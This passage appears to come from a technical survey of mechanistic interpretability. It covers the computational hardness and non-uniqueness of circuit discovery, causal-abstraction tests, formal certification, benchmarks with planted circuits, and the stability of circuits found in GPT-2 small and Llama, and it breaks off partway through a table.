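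Bair and colleagues report that the task-specific heads they found are necessary for a task but not sufficient. When they kept these heads and ablated most of the others, performance was poor. The five mathematics heads would therefore fail a faithfulness test and are not a circuit for mathematics.

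## What has been proved about finding circuits

Checking whether one set of components is a faithful circuit takes a single round of ablations, but the number of possible sets doubles with every extra component. GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets, too many to test. Theorists have proved results, mostly for networks far simpler than a language model, about whether a faster method exists and whether the search would end at one answer.

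### The cost of an exact search

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes multilayer perceptrons, which are made of successive layers of neurons, like the MLP blocks in a transformer. The components are single neurons, and ablating a neuron sets it to zero. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output on its own, either for one known input (the local version) or for every possible input (the global version). A minimum circuit has the fewest neurons of any sufficient circuit. A minimal circuit, as the paper defines it, contains no smaller sufficient circuit, which is stricter than requiring each individual neuron to be necessary.

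Deciding whether a given input has a sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but no method can find one quickly in every case unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

Proofs of this kind show that a network can encode a problem known to be hard. For example, take a network of on-off neurons in which each first-layer neuron switches on certain second-layer neurons, and the output neuron turns on only if the whole second layer is on. A circuit that keeps the output on needs the entire second layer, plus enough first-layer neurons to switch all of it on. Finding the smallest such circuit is equivalent to set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together include every item on a list. A fast way to find minimum circuits would therefore also solve set cover quickly, and set cover is NP-hard.

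The global version is harder still, because even checking a candidate circuit means considering every input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a test set but fail on other inputs.

The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, or if its weights or its number of inputs and outputs are limited. No fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or within a ratio of the minimum arbitrarily close to 1. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out three kinds of algorithm that are allowed to be wrong or slow in rare cases. Counting the sufficient circuits is at least as hard as finding one, so an analyst who has found a circuit generally can't calculate how many others would have passed the same test.

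These are worst-case results, and circuits may be easier to find in trained networks than in the ones used in the proofs, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence suggests otherwise. The local problems can be translated into the satisfiability problem, for which good practical solvers exist. An important open question is whether it is hard to find a minimal circuit of any size for a single input.

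A quasi-minimal circuit is a weaker target that is easy to find. It is sufficient and has at least one known breaking point, a component whose removal stops it from working. If the components are removed one at a time in any fixed order, some removal must turn a working circuit into a broken one, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. Binary search finds such a removal in about eight tests for 144 components. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal, though it may still contain many useless components.

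Removing components in a different order can produce a different circuit. In the model where either head A or head B is enough, removing A first leaves {B}, and removing B first leaves {A}. ACDC, a widely used automated method, also goes through the components in order and drops each one whose removal changes the output only slightly, so it returns one of many candidate circuits, depending partly on the order. ACDC runs quickly, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain why such methods often return circuits with superfluous parts and why the results vary with the settings.

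Intractability and non-uniqueness are separate problems. The product of two primes has only one prime factorization, but no known algorithm for ordinary computers finds it quickly when the primes are large enough. The two-head model has the opposite problem, because both of its circuits are easy to find but there is no reason to choose one over the other.

### Why several circuits can fit

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) proved in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that, under certain assumptions, a transformer has several circuits with little overlap that are all faithful to the same task. They count a circuit as faithful if its accuracy is at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ below the full model's.

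The argument assumes that each part of the circuit adds a roughly fixed amount to the quantity that decides the answer. There are so many subsets of parts that many must have nearly the same total. For example, 40 parts have about 1.1 trillion subsets. If each part contributes between 0 and 1, every total lies between 0 and 40. Dividing that range into 40 billion slots, each a billionth wide, puts an average of about 27 subsets in each slot. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, a tiny difference in the total doesn't change the prediction, so two quite different subsets give the same answer.

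The theorem's weak point is its assumption that contributions add up, which failed when Erramilli ablated the name movers and negative heads together in GPT-2 small. The theorem also depends on a lenient test. Coincidental matches would be much rarer if a circuit had to match the model's score for every token in the vocabulary, because thousands of totals would have to agree at once. The theorem gives a good reason to expect rival circuits but doesn't show how many a particular trained model has. Researchers have counted them exhaustively in small networks, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) summarizes the result as several circuits for one behavior and several interpretations for one circuit.

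*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that breaking the tie in the two-head model requires a preference that treats the two nodes differently. In its version of the model, A and B each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged, so a preference that treats them alike cannot choose between {A} and {B}.

A different kind of experiment distinguishes these circuits. Suppose the input is 0 and the analyst sets A to 1, the value it would have had on the other input. The model's output becomes 1. The circuit {B} leaves A out, so it wrongly predicts that the output stays at 0. The circuit {A} fails in the same way when the analyst sets B to 1, and only {A, B} predicts every result. This changes the question, though, because a circuit must now predict the effects of interventions on all the nodes, including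 those it leaves out.

When at least one candidate passes every test perfectly, adding tests can shrink the set of perfect candidates but cannot enlarge it. But in a large network, redundant paths may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers also use activation patching to test claims about the algorithm a network carries out, and in this setting they call each patch an interchange intervention. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that intervening on the network has the same effect as the matching intervention on the algorithm.

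A simple algorithm for indirect object identification has one internal variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABBA ("Mary and John… John gave a drink to") or ABAB ("Mary and John… Mary gave a drink to"). It answers with the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB. Changing the variable to ABAB while the algorithm runs on the first sentence changes its answer from Mary to John. If the network uses such a variable, then replacing the corresponding part of its activations on that sentence with the values from an ABAB sentence should also change its answer to John. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

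The corresponding part is hard to find because the variable may not be stored in any single neuron. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap the coordinates assigned to the variable, apply the inverse function and run the rest of the network. They train the map so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

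Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map may be arbitrarily complex, a perfect one exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some choice of activations will produce any desired output.
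- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The proof works because the map can compute the algorithm itself. The second condition means that a layer's activations identify the input, so the map can in effect look up that input, compute the value the algorithm's variable would have at that point and write it into one coordinate. The other coordinates retain everything else. When an analyst then swaps in a different value, the result is usually a combination that the network never produces by itself, so the inverse map can be defined to send it to any activations, including ones that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. Countably many inputs produce only countably many of the possible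 activations, which always leaves enough unused ones for the construction.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such a map can be found from limited data, which the theorem doesn't establish. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest sizes learn the task. With a flexible nonlinear map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to solve the task around step 3,000. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes a network that can already do the task. They also show that a model can get a perfect score without using the algorithm.

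Flexible maps did not always succeed. On the task of judging whether two equalities have the same truth value, one proposed algorithm stored the first input and computed the answer from it in a single step. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% with every map tested, probably because the maps weren't complex enough. In another test, a map trained on sentences with one set of names scored poorly on sentences with different names. Testing on new names can therefore reveal a map that has only memorized its examples.

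### What a linear map restores

A linear map can't act as a lookup table, so the proof doesn't apply to it and the score is informative again. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps scored close to 100% only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose at roughly the same rate as the model's. In the network trained on the equality task, linear maps recovered the algorithm's variables well in the early layers but much less well in the third. This difference disappeared with nonlinear maps, so a conclusion about where a variable is located can depend on which maps the analyst allows.

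This restriction is a prior, like those in the earlier inverse problems. It assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they don't always. The restriction also doesn't fully solve the problem, because linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. And a high score for one algorithm doesn't rule out a high score for an incompatible one.

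*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar result about comparing circuits. If two models give the same outputs, then a non-minimal circuit from one and a non-minimal circuit from the other always count as having equivalent interpretations when there are no limits on the permitted alignments. Saying that two circuits implement "the same algorithm" is therefore meaningful only if the alignments are restricted, and the analyst has to defend the restriction on other grounds.

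### Guarantees for a circuit already found

It is easier to prove things about a circuit after someone has chosen it. Researchers normally check faithfulness on a sample of inputs, which leaves open what happens between them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify a circuit over a continuous range instead. They require

$$\|f_C(z \mid \bar C = \alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in } Z$$

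where $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ the circuit, $\alpha$ the fixed values that replace everything outside it, and $Z$ a set of small neighborhoods around chosen inputs. A second guarantee keeps the input fixed and lets the replacement values vary over everything the network could produce on a continuous set of inputs.

Proving the first guarantee starts with joining the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then calculates limits on how far the two outputs can differ for any input in the range. A successful verification covers infinitely many inputs, which sampling cannot do.

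They tested this on small image classifiers. The circuits were made of neurons for handwritten digits (MNIST), and of convolutional filters for everyday objects (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and images for guiding a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). Both methods in the table remove components one at a time, but one checks faithfulness on samples while the other certifies it at every step.

| Dataset | Average size, sampled | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole range | Average size, certified | Average time to certify |
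|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits hold over the whole range by construction, and they are only slightly larger than those found by sampling. The sampled searches took less than a second. When the replacement values varied, between 33% and 63% of circuits found with zero or average replacements held up, and certification took up to 90 minutes on average. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, so nobody can currently certify a large language model's circuit this way.

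The certificate also does not rule out other circuits, since two different circuits can both be certified. A search that starts from other examples may return a different circuit, a problem that *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses with guarantees about changes in the dataset.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality, using a network with two binary inputs and six nodes. The nodes compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ (exclusive or) gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The output combines all six nodes with $\oplus$. The duplicates cancel, so the network computes $x_2$. A circuit is faithful here if it gives $x_2$ for all four possible inputs, and the example is small enough to count every faithful circuit.

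| Requirement | Circuits that meet it, out of 64 subsets |
|---|---|
| Faithful | 16 |
| Quasi-minimal: removing some part breaks it | 16 |
| Locally minimal: removing any one part breaks it | 8 |
| Subset-minimal: no smaller circuit inside it is faithful | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal: no faithful circuit is smaller | 1 |

Quasi-minimality rules out no circuits in this case. The first three nodes form a locally minimal circuit, but the second and third can be removed together because the first is sufficient alone. The second and fourth nodes form a subset-minimal circuit that shares no nodes with the smallest one. Only the strictest requirement gives a unique answer here, and in the two-head model more than one circuit meets even that requirement.

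A single pass that removes parts one at a time guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit in general, but it guarantees a subset-minimal one if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never breaks it. One pass is then enough because a part that couldn't be removed from a larger circuit can't become removable later. Faithfulness isn't monotonic in the six-node network, where the first node alone is a faithful circuit but the first and second together are not. Hadad and colleagues proved that requiring both of their guarantees makes faithfulness monotonic, provided the range of replacement values covers the range of inputs and includes every mixture of values from different inputs. Roughly, the certificate then already covers any value an added part could contribute.

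Monotonicity also gives a way to find the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest circuit is the smallest set that contains at least one member of every blocking set. In the two-head model, the only blocking set is {A, B}, so either head alone is a smallest circuit. Finding this set is NP-hard in general, but existing solvers can often do it. The image experiments used only blocking sets of up to three components, which gave a lower limit on circuit size. Some of the circuits found by ordinary removal were exactly that size.

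### Weights that the function determines

The solution can be unique when the unknown is a network's weights rather than a circuit. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) asked whether a network's outputs on all inputs determine its weights. Their networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Reordering the neurons in a layer never changes the network's outputs, and neither does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Weights are identifiable if these are the only changes that leave the outputs the same on all inputs.

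Grillo and Montúfar proved that identifiable weights exist whenever the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two. These weights fill an open region of the possible weights, so they remain identifiable after small enough changes. The proof uses the shape of the network's function, which is made of flat pieces joined along creases. Each crease marks where some neuron switches on or off, so the creases provide information about the weights.

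"Most" in the title refers to architectures, and the theorem doesn't establish that training leads to identifiable weights. The same paper constructs another open region in which no neuron can be removed, yet the weights can vary continuously without changing the function. So even for weights, having no removable neurons doesn't guarantee uniqueness.

Identifiable weights also don't determine a circuit. Take the network

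$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

The example network has two inputs and two hidden neurons, and its creases lie along the lines $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0$. These creases and the slopes on either side determine all its weights, apart from reordering and rescaling. Suppose the behavior is "the output exceeds 2 when both inputs are 1". The full network gives 7, the first neuron alone gives 3 and the second alone gives 4. Each neuron is therefore a sufficient circuit of the smallest possible size, and the two circuits don't overlap. The neurons aren't copies of each other, so circuits can tie for smallest even when the network has no duplicate parts.

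## Small networks in which every candidate can be checked

The theorems on rival circuits don't establish how many rivals a particular trained network has. Nobody can count them in a language model, but a network with only a few neurons has so few subsets that a computer can test each one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this for multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. They asked whether interpretability researchers' usual tests lead to a single explanation, and found many explanations at every stage of the search.

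### Two ways to search

Méloux and colleagues sort research on circuits into two strategies. "Where-then-what" first finds a circuit that reproduces the behavior and then works out which algorithm the circuit implements. "What-then-where" starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for a place in the network that might store the algorithm's internal variables.

A hand-built network shows how either strategy can end in more than one place. Its task is exclusive or (XOR), and it has four ReLU neurons:

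$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad s = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The output is $p + q + s - 2t$, and the network's answer is 1 if the output exceeds 0.75.

| Inputs | p | q | s | t | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
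| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons p and q can do the task alone, because p responds when only $x_1$ is 1 and q responds when only $x_2$ is 1. Neurons s and t can also do it alone, because s counts the ones and t cancels the count when there are two. Deleting either pair lowers the output in the middle rows from 2 to 1, which is still above the cutoff. Of the 16 subsets of these neurons, six give the right answer in every row, and only {p, q} and {s, t} are minimal. They share no neurons and use different algorithms. {p, q} detects when a particular input is on and the other is off, while {s, t} detects when at least one input is on but not both.

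### Counting the explanations of XOR

The hand-built example proves little about trained networks because its weights were chosen to make a point. Méloux and colleagues trained a small network on XOR, deleted combinations of its parts and ran what was left on the four possible inputs. They found 85 circuits that gave the correct output every time.

The next step in where-then-what is to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. Neurons output a range of numbers, so the analyst has to decide which values count as 0 and which as 1. In the hand-built network, s takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If anything above 0 counts as 1, s is an OR gate, but if only 2 counts as 1, it is an AND gate. The rest of the circuit limits the choice. In {s, t}, s can't be an AND gate, because s and t would then each have the same label for the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), which need different answers. Treating s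 as OR and t as AND does work, and it still works if the analyst swaps the labels 0 and 1 on either neuron or both, so this circuit has four interpretations.

The 85 circuits in the trained network had an average of 535.8 interpretations each. That makes about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and an interpretation for a function that fits in a table with four rows.

For what-then-where, the team took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for mappings, which assign each internal variable of an algorithm to a set of neurons. A mapping is perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, and minimal if it includes no unnecessary neurons. In a network consisting only of s and t, assigning "at least one input is 1" to s and "both inputs are 1" to t gives a perfect mapping, because the network outputs 1 exactly when s is at least 1 and t is 0, even if those values come from different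 runs.

The team found 159 perfect minimal mappings for the two algorithms, so interchange interventions did not determine which algorithm the network uses or where it stores the variables. Sutter and colleagues had obtained perfect scores for implausible algorithms by allowing very flexible alignment maps. That flexibility can't explain the result here, because each mapping only assigns a few variables to a few neurons, and there are finitely many ways to do so.

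The number of explanations rose steeply as Méloux and colleagues made the hidden layers wider. It fell when they trained one network on several Boolean functions at once, probably because a network that computes more functions has fewer neurons left for duplicate routes. They also searched a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found 3,209 circuits that passed. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a network that takes that many inputs has too many subsets to enumerate. This kind of search therefore has to be limited to a small part of the network, and its count doesn't cover the rest.

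### How much the counts depend on the rules

The figure of 85 probably overstates the number of real rivals. Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that makes no errors, without requiring it to be minimal, so some of the 85 may be others with useless parts attached. In the hand-built network, four of the six perfect circuits are padded versions of {p, q} or {s, t}, which leaves two real rivals.

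Counting interpretations raises the same problem. The four interpretations of {s, t} all describe one computation, with the names of the values switched. Every neuron whose labels can be switched freely doubles the count, so six such neurons turn one interpretation into 64. An average of 535.8 interpretations therefore doesn't mean 535.8 different ideas about how a circuit works. Interpretations like "one without the other" and "at least one but not both" would still count as different under any sensible method, because they use different intermediate facts and imply different results if someone interferes with those facts.

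The number of perfect circuits also depends on how parts are removed. Deleting a part has the same effect as setting its output to zero, the replacement that Wang and colleagues found unreliable in GPT-2 small. With average values in place of zeros, the hand-built network has five perfect circuits instead of six. The circuit {p, q, t} fails because s now adds its average of 1 to every row, which raises the output for (0, 0) above the cutoff. But {p, q} and {s, t} pass under either rule. A different replacement would probably change the figure of 85 as well, though there is no reason to expect it to reduce that figure to one.

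The search covered only the sparser circuits, so the count of 85 excludes any perfect circuit that keeps most of the network. Those would mostly be smaller perfect circuits with unnecessary components added, and leaving them out makes the count more informative, if anything.

A more serious worry is that four yes-or-no answers are a weak test. Random guessing would get all four right one time in 16, but it would get 20 right only about one time in a million. A researcher who tests a language model's circuit on thousands of prompts, and compares scores instead of answers, is using a much stricter test. The MNIST result is some evidence that the problem extends beyond four-row tables, since handwritten digits vary much more than the inputs in such a table.

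It is less clear whether tiny networks are a guide to large ones, because the two trends that Méloux and colleagues found lead to opposite predictions. Language models are much wider, which should mean more competing explanations, but they also learn an enormous number of tasks at once, which should mean fewer. Experiments on XOR can't show which effect is larger. The direct evidence from language models suggests many competing explanations, since Chen and colleagues and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) both found circuits for the same task that differ greatly in their components.

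Méloux and colleagues also ask whether anyone needs a unique explanation. A pragmatic researcher could settle for one that makes it possible to predict or control the network's behavior, while a researcher who wants to understand the network could demand stricter tests. In the hand-built example, either circuit predicts all four answers perfectly, but knowing only one is not enough for control. If someone deletes {p, q} to switch off XOR, the network still computes XOR through the second circuit.

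### Why comparing outputs is not enough

Two circuits that agree on every normal input can be compared on abnormal ones, but which circuit looks better depends on the inputs the analyst chooses. On (0, 10), the full hand-built network outputs 2, so its answer is 1. The circuit {p, q} outputs 10, which gives the same answer, while {s, t} outputs −8, which doesn't. On (0.4, 0.4), the full network outputs 0.8 and again answers 1. Here {s, t} also outputs 0.8 while {p, q} outputs 0, so the ranking is reversed, and neither circuit reproduces the full network everywhere.

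In a trained XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, several circuits also answer all four inputs correctly, and many of these differ by more than added components. Adding noise to the inputs makes all of them disagree with the full network at times, but neither noise nor much larger inputs clearly separate the two best. If the network is trained on clean inputs instead of noisy ones, the tests separate the circuits better but favor different ones, since one circuit does better with noise and another with large inputs. Some circuits outperform the full network under noise, which is a problem for using noise to choose between circuits, because a circuit that outperforms the network doesn't describe it faithfully.

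Training on four points barely determines what the network should do on other inputs. Its behavior on those inputs is largely an accident of training, and there is no particular reason to expect a circuit to match it.

Intervening on the neurons is more informative. If {p, q} were the whole explanation, changing t would make no difference, but deleting t raises the output on (1, 1) from 0 to 2, which is wrong. Deleting s as well corrects the error. {s, t} passes the deletion test, because deleting p, q or both never changes an answer, but it fails when values are swapped instead. Giving p the value it has on (1, 0) while the network runs on (0, 0) raises the output to 1, which changes the answer. Only the full set of four neurons passes both tests, just as only {A, B} passed the stricter test in the two-head model.

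In the trained two-by-two network, swaps inside the circuit slightly favor one of the two leading candidates. A better tiebreaker is to transplant a whole circuit's activations from one run into another, and then do the same with everything outside the circuit. Only one set of neurons gets the top score when the analyst checks both that the rest of the network can't produce the answer without those neurons and that changing the rest doesn't spoil the answer. Several choices of connections between those neurons still tie, so these tests don't single out one circuit.

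### What makes rivals more or less common

Changing how a network is trained might reduce the number of rival circuits that tests can't rule out. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) examined this by training small perceptrons on Boolean tasks while varying their design and training. Wider hidden layers led to a significantly larger number of equivalent circuits, in line with Méloux and colleagues. Methods that push a network toward sparsity, including L1 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights, were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

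The weak effect of L1 is less surprising given the earlier linear example, where the same penalty left one large effect tied with two smaller ones. A sparse network can also contain duplicates. For example, it could consist of two routes, each with few connections and each able to perform the whole task alone.

Task difficulty strongly predicted the number of redundant circuits. As tasks became simpler, this number rose, even though the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway. Both findings make sense if most of the circuits are that same pathway with different useless parts attached. In that case, the raw count would be highest where the causal pathway is least ambiguous. It would be more useful to report how many distinct circuits remain after removing every unnecessary part from each, and how much those circuits overlap.

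### Building a network around a known circuit

A different approach is to choose a circuit first and then build a network that implements it, so that researchers can check whether a discovery method finds that circuit. The Tracr compiler makes such networks, but they differ greatly from ordinarily trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and a method tuned on them might fail on other networks.

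Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic ones. Their collection has 86 small transformers, of which 85 carry out Tracr programs and one carries out a simplified version of the indirect object identification circuit. To make one, they take a compiled Tracr model and assign each of its attention heads to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of a new, untrained transformer. MLP blocks correspond layer by layer. The new transformer has up to four heads per layer, usually more than the program needs, so some heads have no assigned role. Training then combines three goals:

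- On ordinary runs, the new transformer should give the right answer.
- When the same swap is made in an assigned part of the new transformer and in its counterpart in the compiled model, the two should give the same answer.
- When a part with no assigned role receives its value from another input, the answer should stay the same.

Gupta and colleagues added the last goal to an existing method, interchange intervention training. Without it, the assigned parts can work exactly as required while the spare parts also contribute to the answer. Swapping the spare parts often changed the answer in comparison models trained without this goal, but had little effect in models trained with it. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until both kinds of swap gave the required answer every time on separate validation data.

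Even with a planted circuit, which parts seem to matter depends on how the analyst removes them. Replacing outputs with averages affected the answers only for parts inside the circuit, but replacing them with zeros also affected the answers for parts outside it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero ablation is unreliable. The training goals allow this result. If a part outside the circuit always outputs 1, taking its value from another input changes nothing, so the third goal can't rule it out. But if the rest of the network comes to rely on that 1, replacing it with zero will break the network. Whether such a part belongs in the circuit depends on how "circuit" is defined, even in a network built to contain a known one.

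To check how realistic the planted models were, they ran ACDC on planted, compiled and normally trained models for the same tasks. The results on the planted models tracked those on the normally trained models more closely than the results on the compiled models did. In the one layer they plotted, the planted model's weight distribution also looked much more like a normally trained model's than the compiled model's did.

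Gupta and colleagues then compared five discovery methods on the 16 models. ACDC did best overall, and EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) was statistically indistinguishable from it. EAP-IG estimates the effect of every connection from gradients taken at several points between two inputs. Plain edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses a single point, did poorly. But the models had unusually small gradients, possibly because they had been trained to perfection, and this would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst case, meaning that a method that fails on it will not be faithful on the largest models. The small gradients make that doubtful, since a method could fail because of how these models were made.

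### How well current methods recover it

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, uses one InterpBench model alongside four ordinary language models. Discovery methods score each connection, and for the InterpBench model, the benchmark checks these scores against the known circuit planted in it. It does this using the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing should score about 0.5.

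The ordinary models have no known circuit, so for them the benchmark measures faithfulness. It builds circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and calculates how far their behavior is from the full model's on average, with zero being a perfect match. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both kinds of model after an open competition. In the table, "average" means that a connection's normal value is replaced with an average, and "contrasting" means that it is replaced with the connection's value on a contrasting input.

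| Method | Recovery of the planted circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| EAP, average | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, contrasting | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, contrasting | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG on activations, contrasting | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The best recovery score here is 0.81, which is clearly better than chance but far from finding the circuit. In a network with 1,000 connections, 20 of them in the planted circuit, a score of 0.81 would mean that a typical planted connection has about 186 irrelevant ones ranked above it. The small differences between methods probably mean little, because the random ranking scored 0.06 away from its expected value and the whole column comes from one model.

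The two columns also rank the methods differently. EAP with average replacement came second at recovering the planted circuit, yet its circuits for GPT-2 small were about ten times as far from the full model as those of the other methods. EAP-IG on inputs had the worst recovery score of the four, but its circuits matched GPT-2 small as well as any other method's. The columns cover different networks and tasks, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat success at reproducing a model's behavior as evidence that a method has found the right parts.

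The competition did not narrow this gap. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, several of which slightly improved on the best earlier faithfulness scores. Arad and colleagues list no recovery score on the planted model for any entry, so the best reported recovery scores on that model still come from the older methods.

### Why a recovered circuit may still have rivals

A perfect score of 1.0 would show that a method can find the circuit the builders had in mind, but not that this circuit is the only one that passes the usual tests.

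Someone could deliberately plant both neurons in the network $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ from the discussion of identifiable weights, and swaps would confirm that each one affects the output as intended. A method that returned both would get full marks on the benchmark. But either neuron alone was enough for the behavior in that example, so each is a smaller circuit that is also faithful. A method that returned only one of them would get a lower score.

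Planting a circuit removes some kinds of rival. Swapping the value of a spare head in an InterpBench model almost never changes the answer, so the spare heads are unlikely to contain a complete second mechanism like {s, t}. This makes these models easier test cases than naturally trained ones, whose training doesn't discourage backups like those in GPT-2 small. A high score on planted circuits may therefore overstate how well a method will do on models with redundancy.

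*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) found a difference in the same direction. It turned the informal requirements for a circuit into statistical tests. Circuits that researchers had hard-coded into a model met the ideal versions of these requirements, while circuits they had discovered in trained transformers met them only to varying degrees. The tests can evaluate a circuit without searching through the alternatives, which makes them practical for large models, but passing them doesn't show how many alternatives exist.

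Testing every candidate circuit in a small planted model would take little compute. A transformer with two layers, each with four heads and an MLP block, has ten components and only 1,024 subsets of them. A researcher could test them all and report how many are as faithful as the planted circuit, and how many of those are minimal. Testing every subset of connections would take longer because there are many more of them. But the results for heads and MLP blocks alone would show whether a method that misses the planted circuit has made a mistake or found another valid answer, which a recovery score can't show.

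## How far circuits change when discovery is repeated

An ordinary language model has no planted circuit, so researchers can't check a discovery method's answer against a known one. But they can repeat the search on slightly different data and see how much of the circuit stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a model about ten times larger. The circuits often changed considerably, and more than one stage of the search contributed to the variation.

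### From one input to a circuit

The search starts with activation patching on a single prompt. Call the change in the output $S(e, x_i, \tilde x_i)$, where $e$ is the patched connection, $x_i$ the prompt and $\tilde x_i$ the contrasting prompt. The next step is to average over a dataset of $n$ prompts:

$$\hat\mu_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i, \tilde x_i)$$

Finally, a selection rule turns the averages for all the connections into a circuit, usually by keeping those above a cutoff.

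Méloux and colleagues computed $S$ exactly for the connections in GPT-2 small on two tasks, indirect object identification and "greater-than", in which the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt. For a typical connection, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts was about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching (EAP) instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

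They describe the spread in the exact scores as instability at the base of the method. That is a little harsh, because the exact effect on a given prompt is the same every time, and the spread reflects real differences between prompts. Averaging also reduces its effect. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 1,000 independent prompts will typically be within about 1.6% of the true value. Averaging reduces EAP's random errors in the same way, but not any consistent bias in its estimates.

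The errors that remain matter most near the cutoff, where a small one can add or drop a whole connection.

### Overlap between repeated searches

Méloux and colleagues built 100 bootstrap datasets for each model and task by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed. They ran EAP-IG on each one and compared every pair of resulting circuits. The mean Jaccard index was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would each contain about 72% of the other's connections. The mean was 0.790 when they generated new datasets for the same tasks, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. All three means are below 0.8, which they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

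These averages cover very different cases. In the table, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Subject-verb agreement is the task of choosing a singular or plural verb to match the subject.

| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Circuit error, bootstrap | Circuit error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
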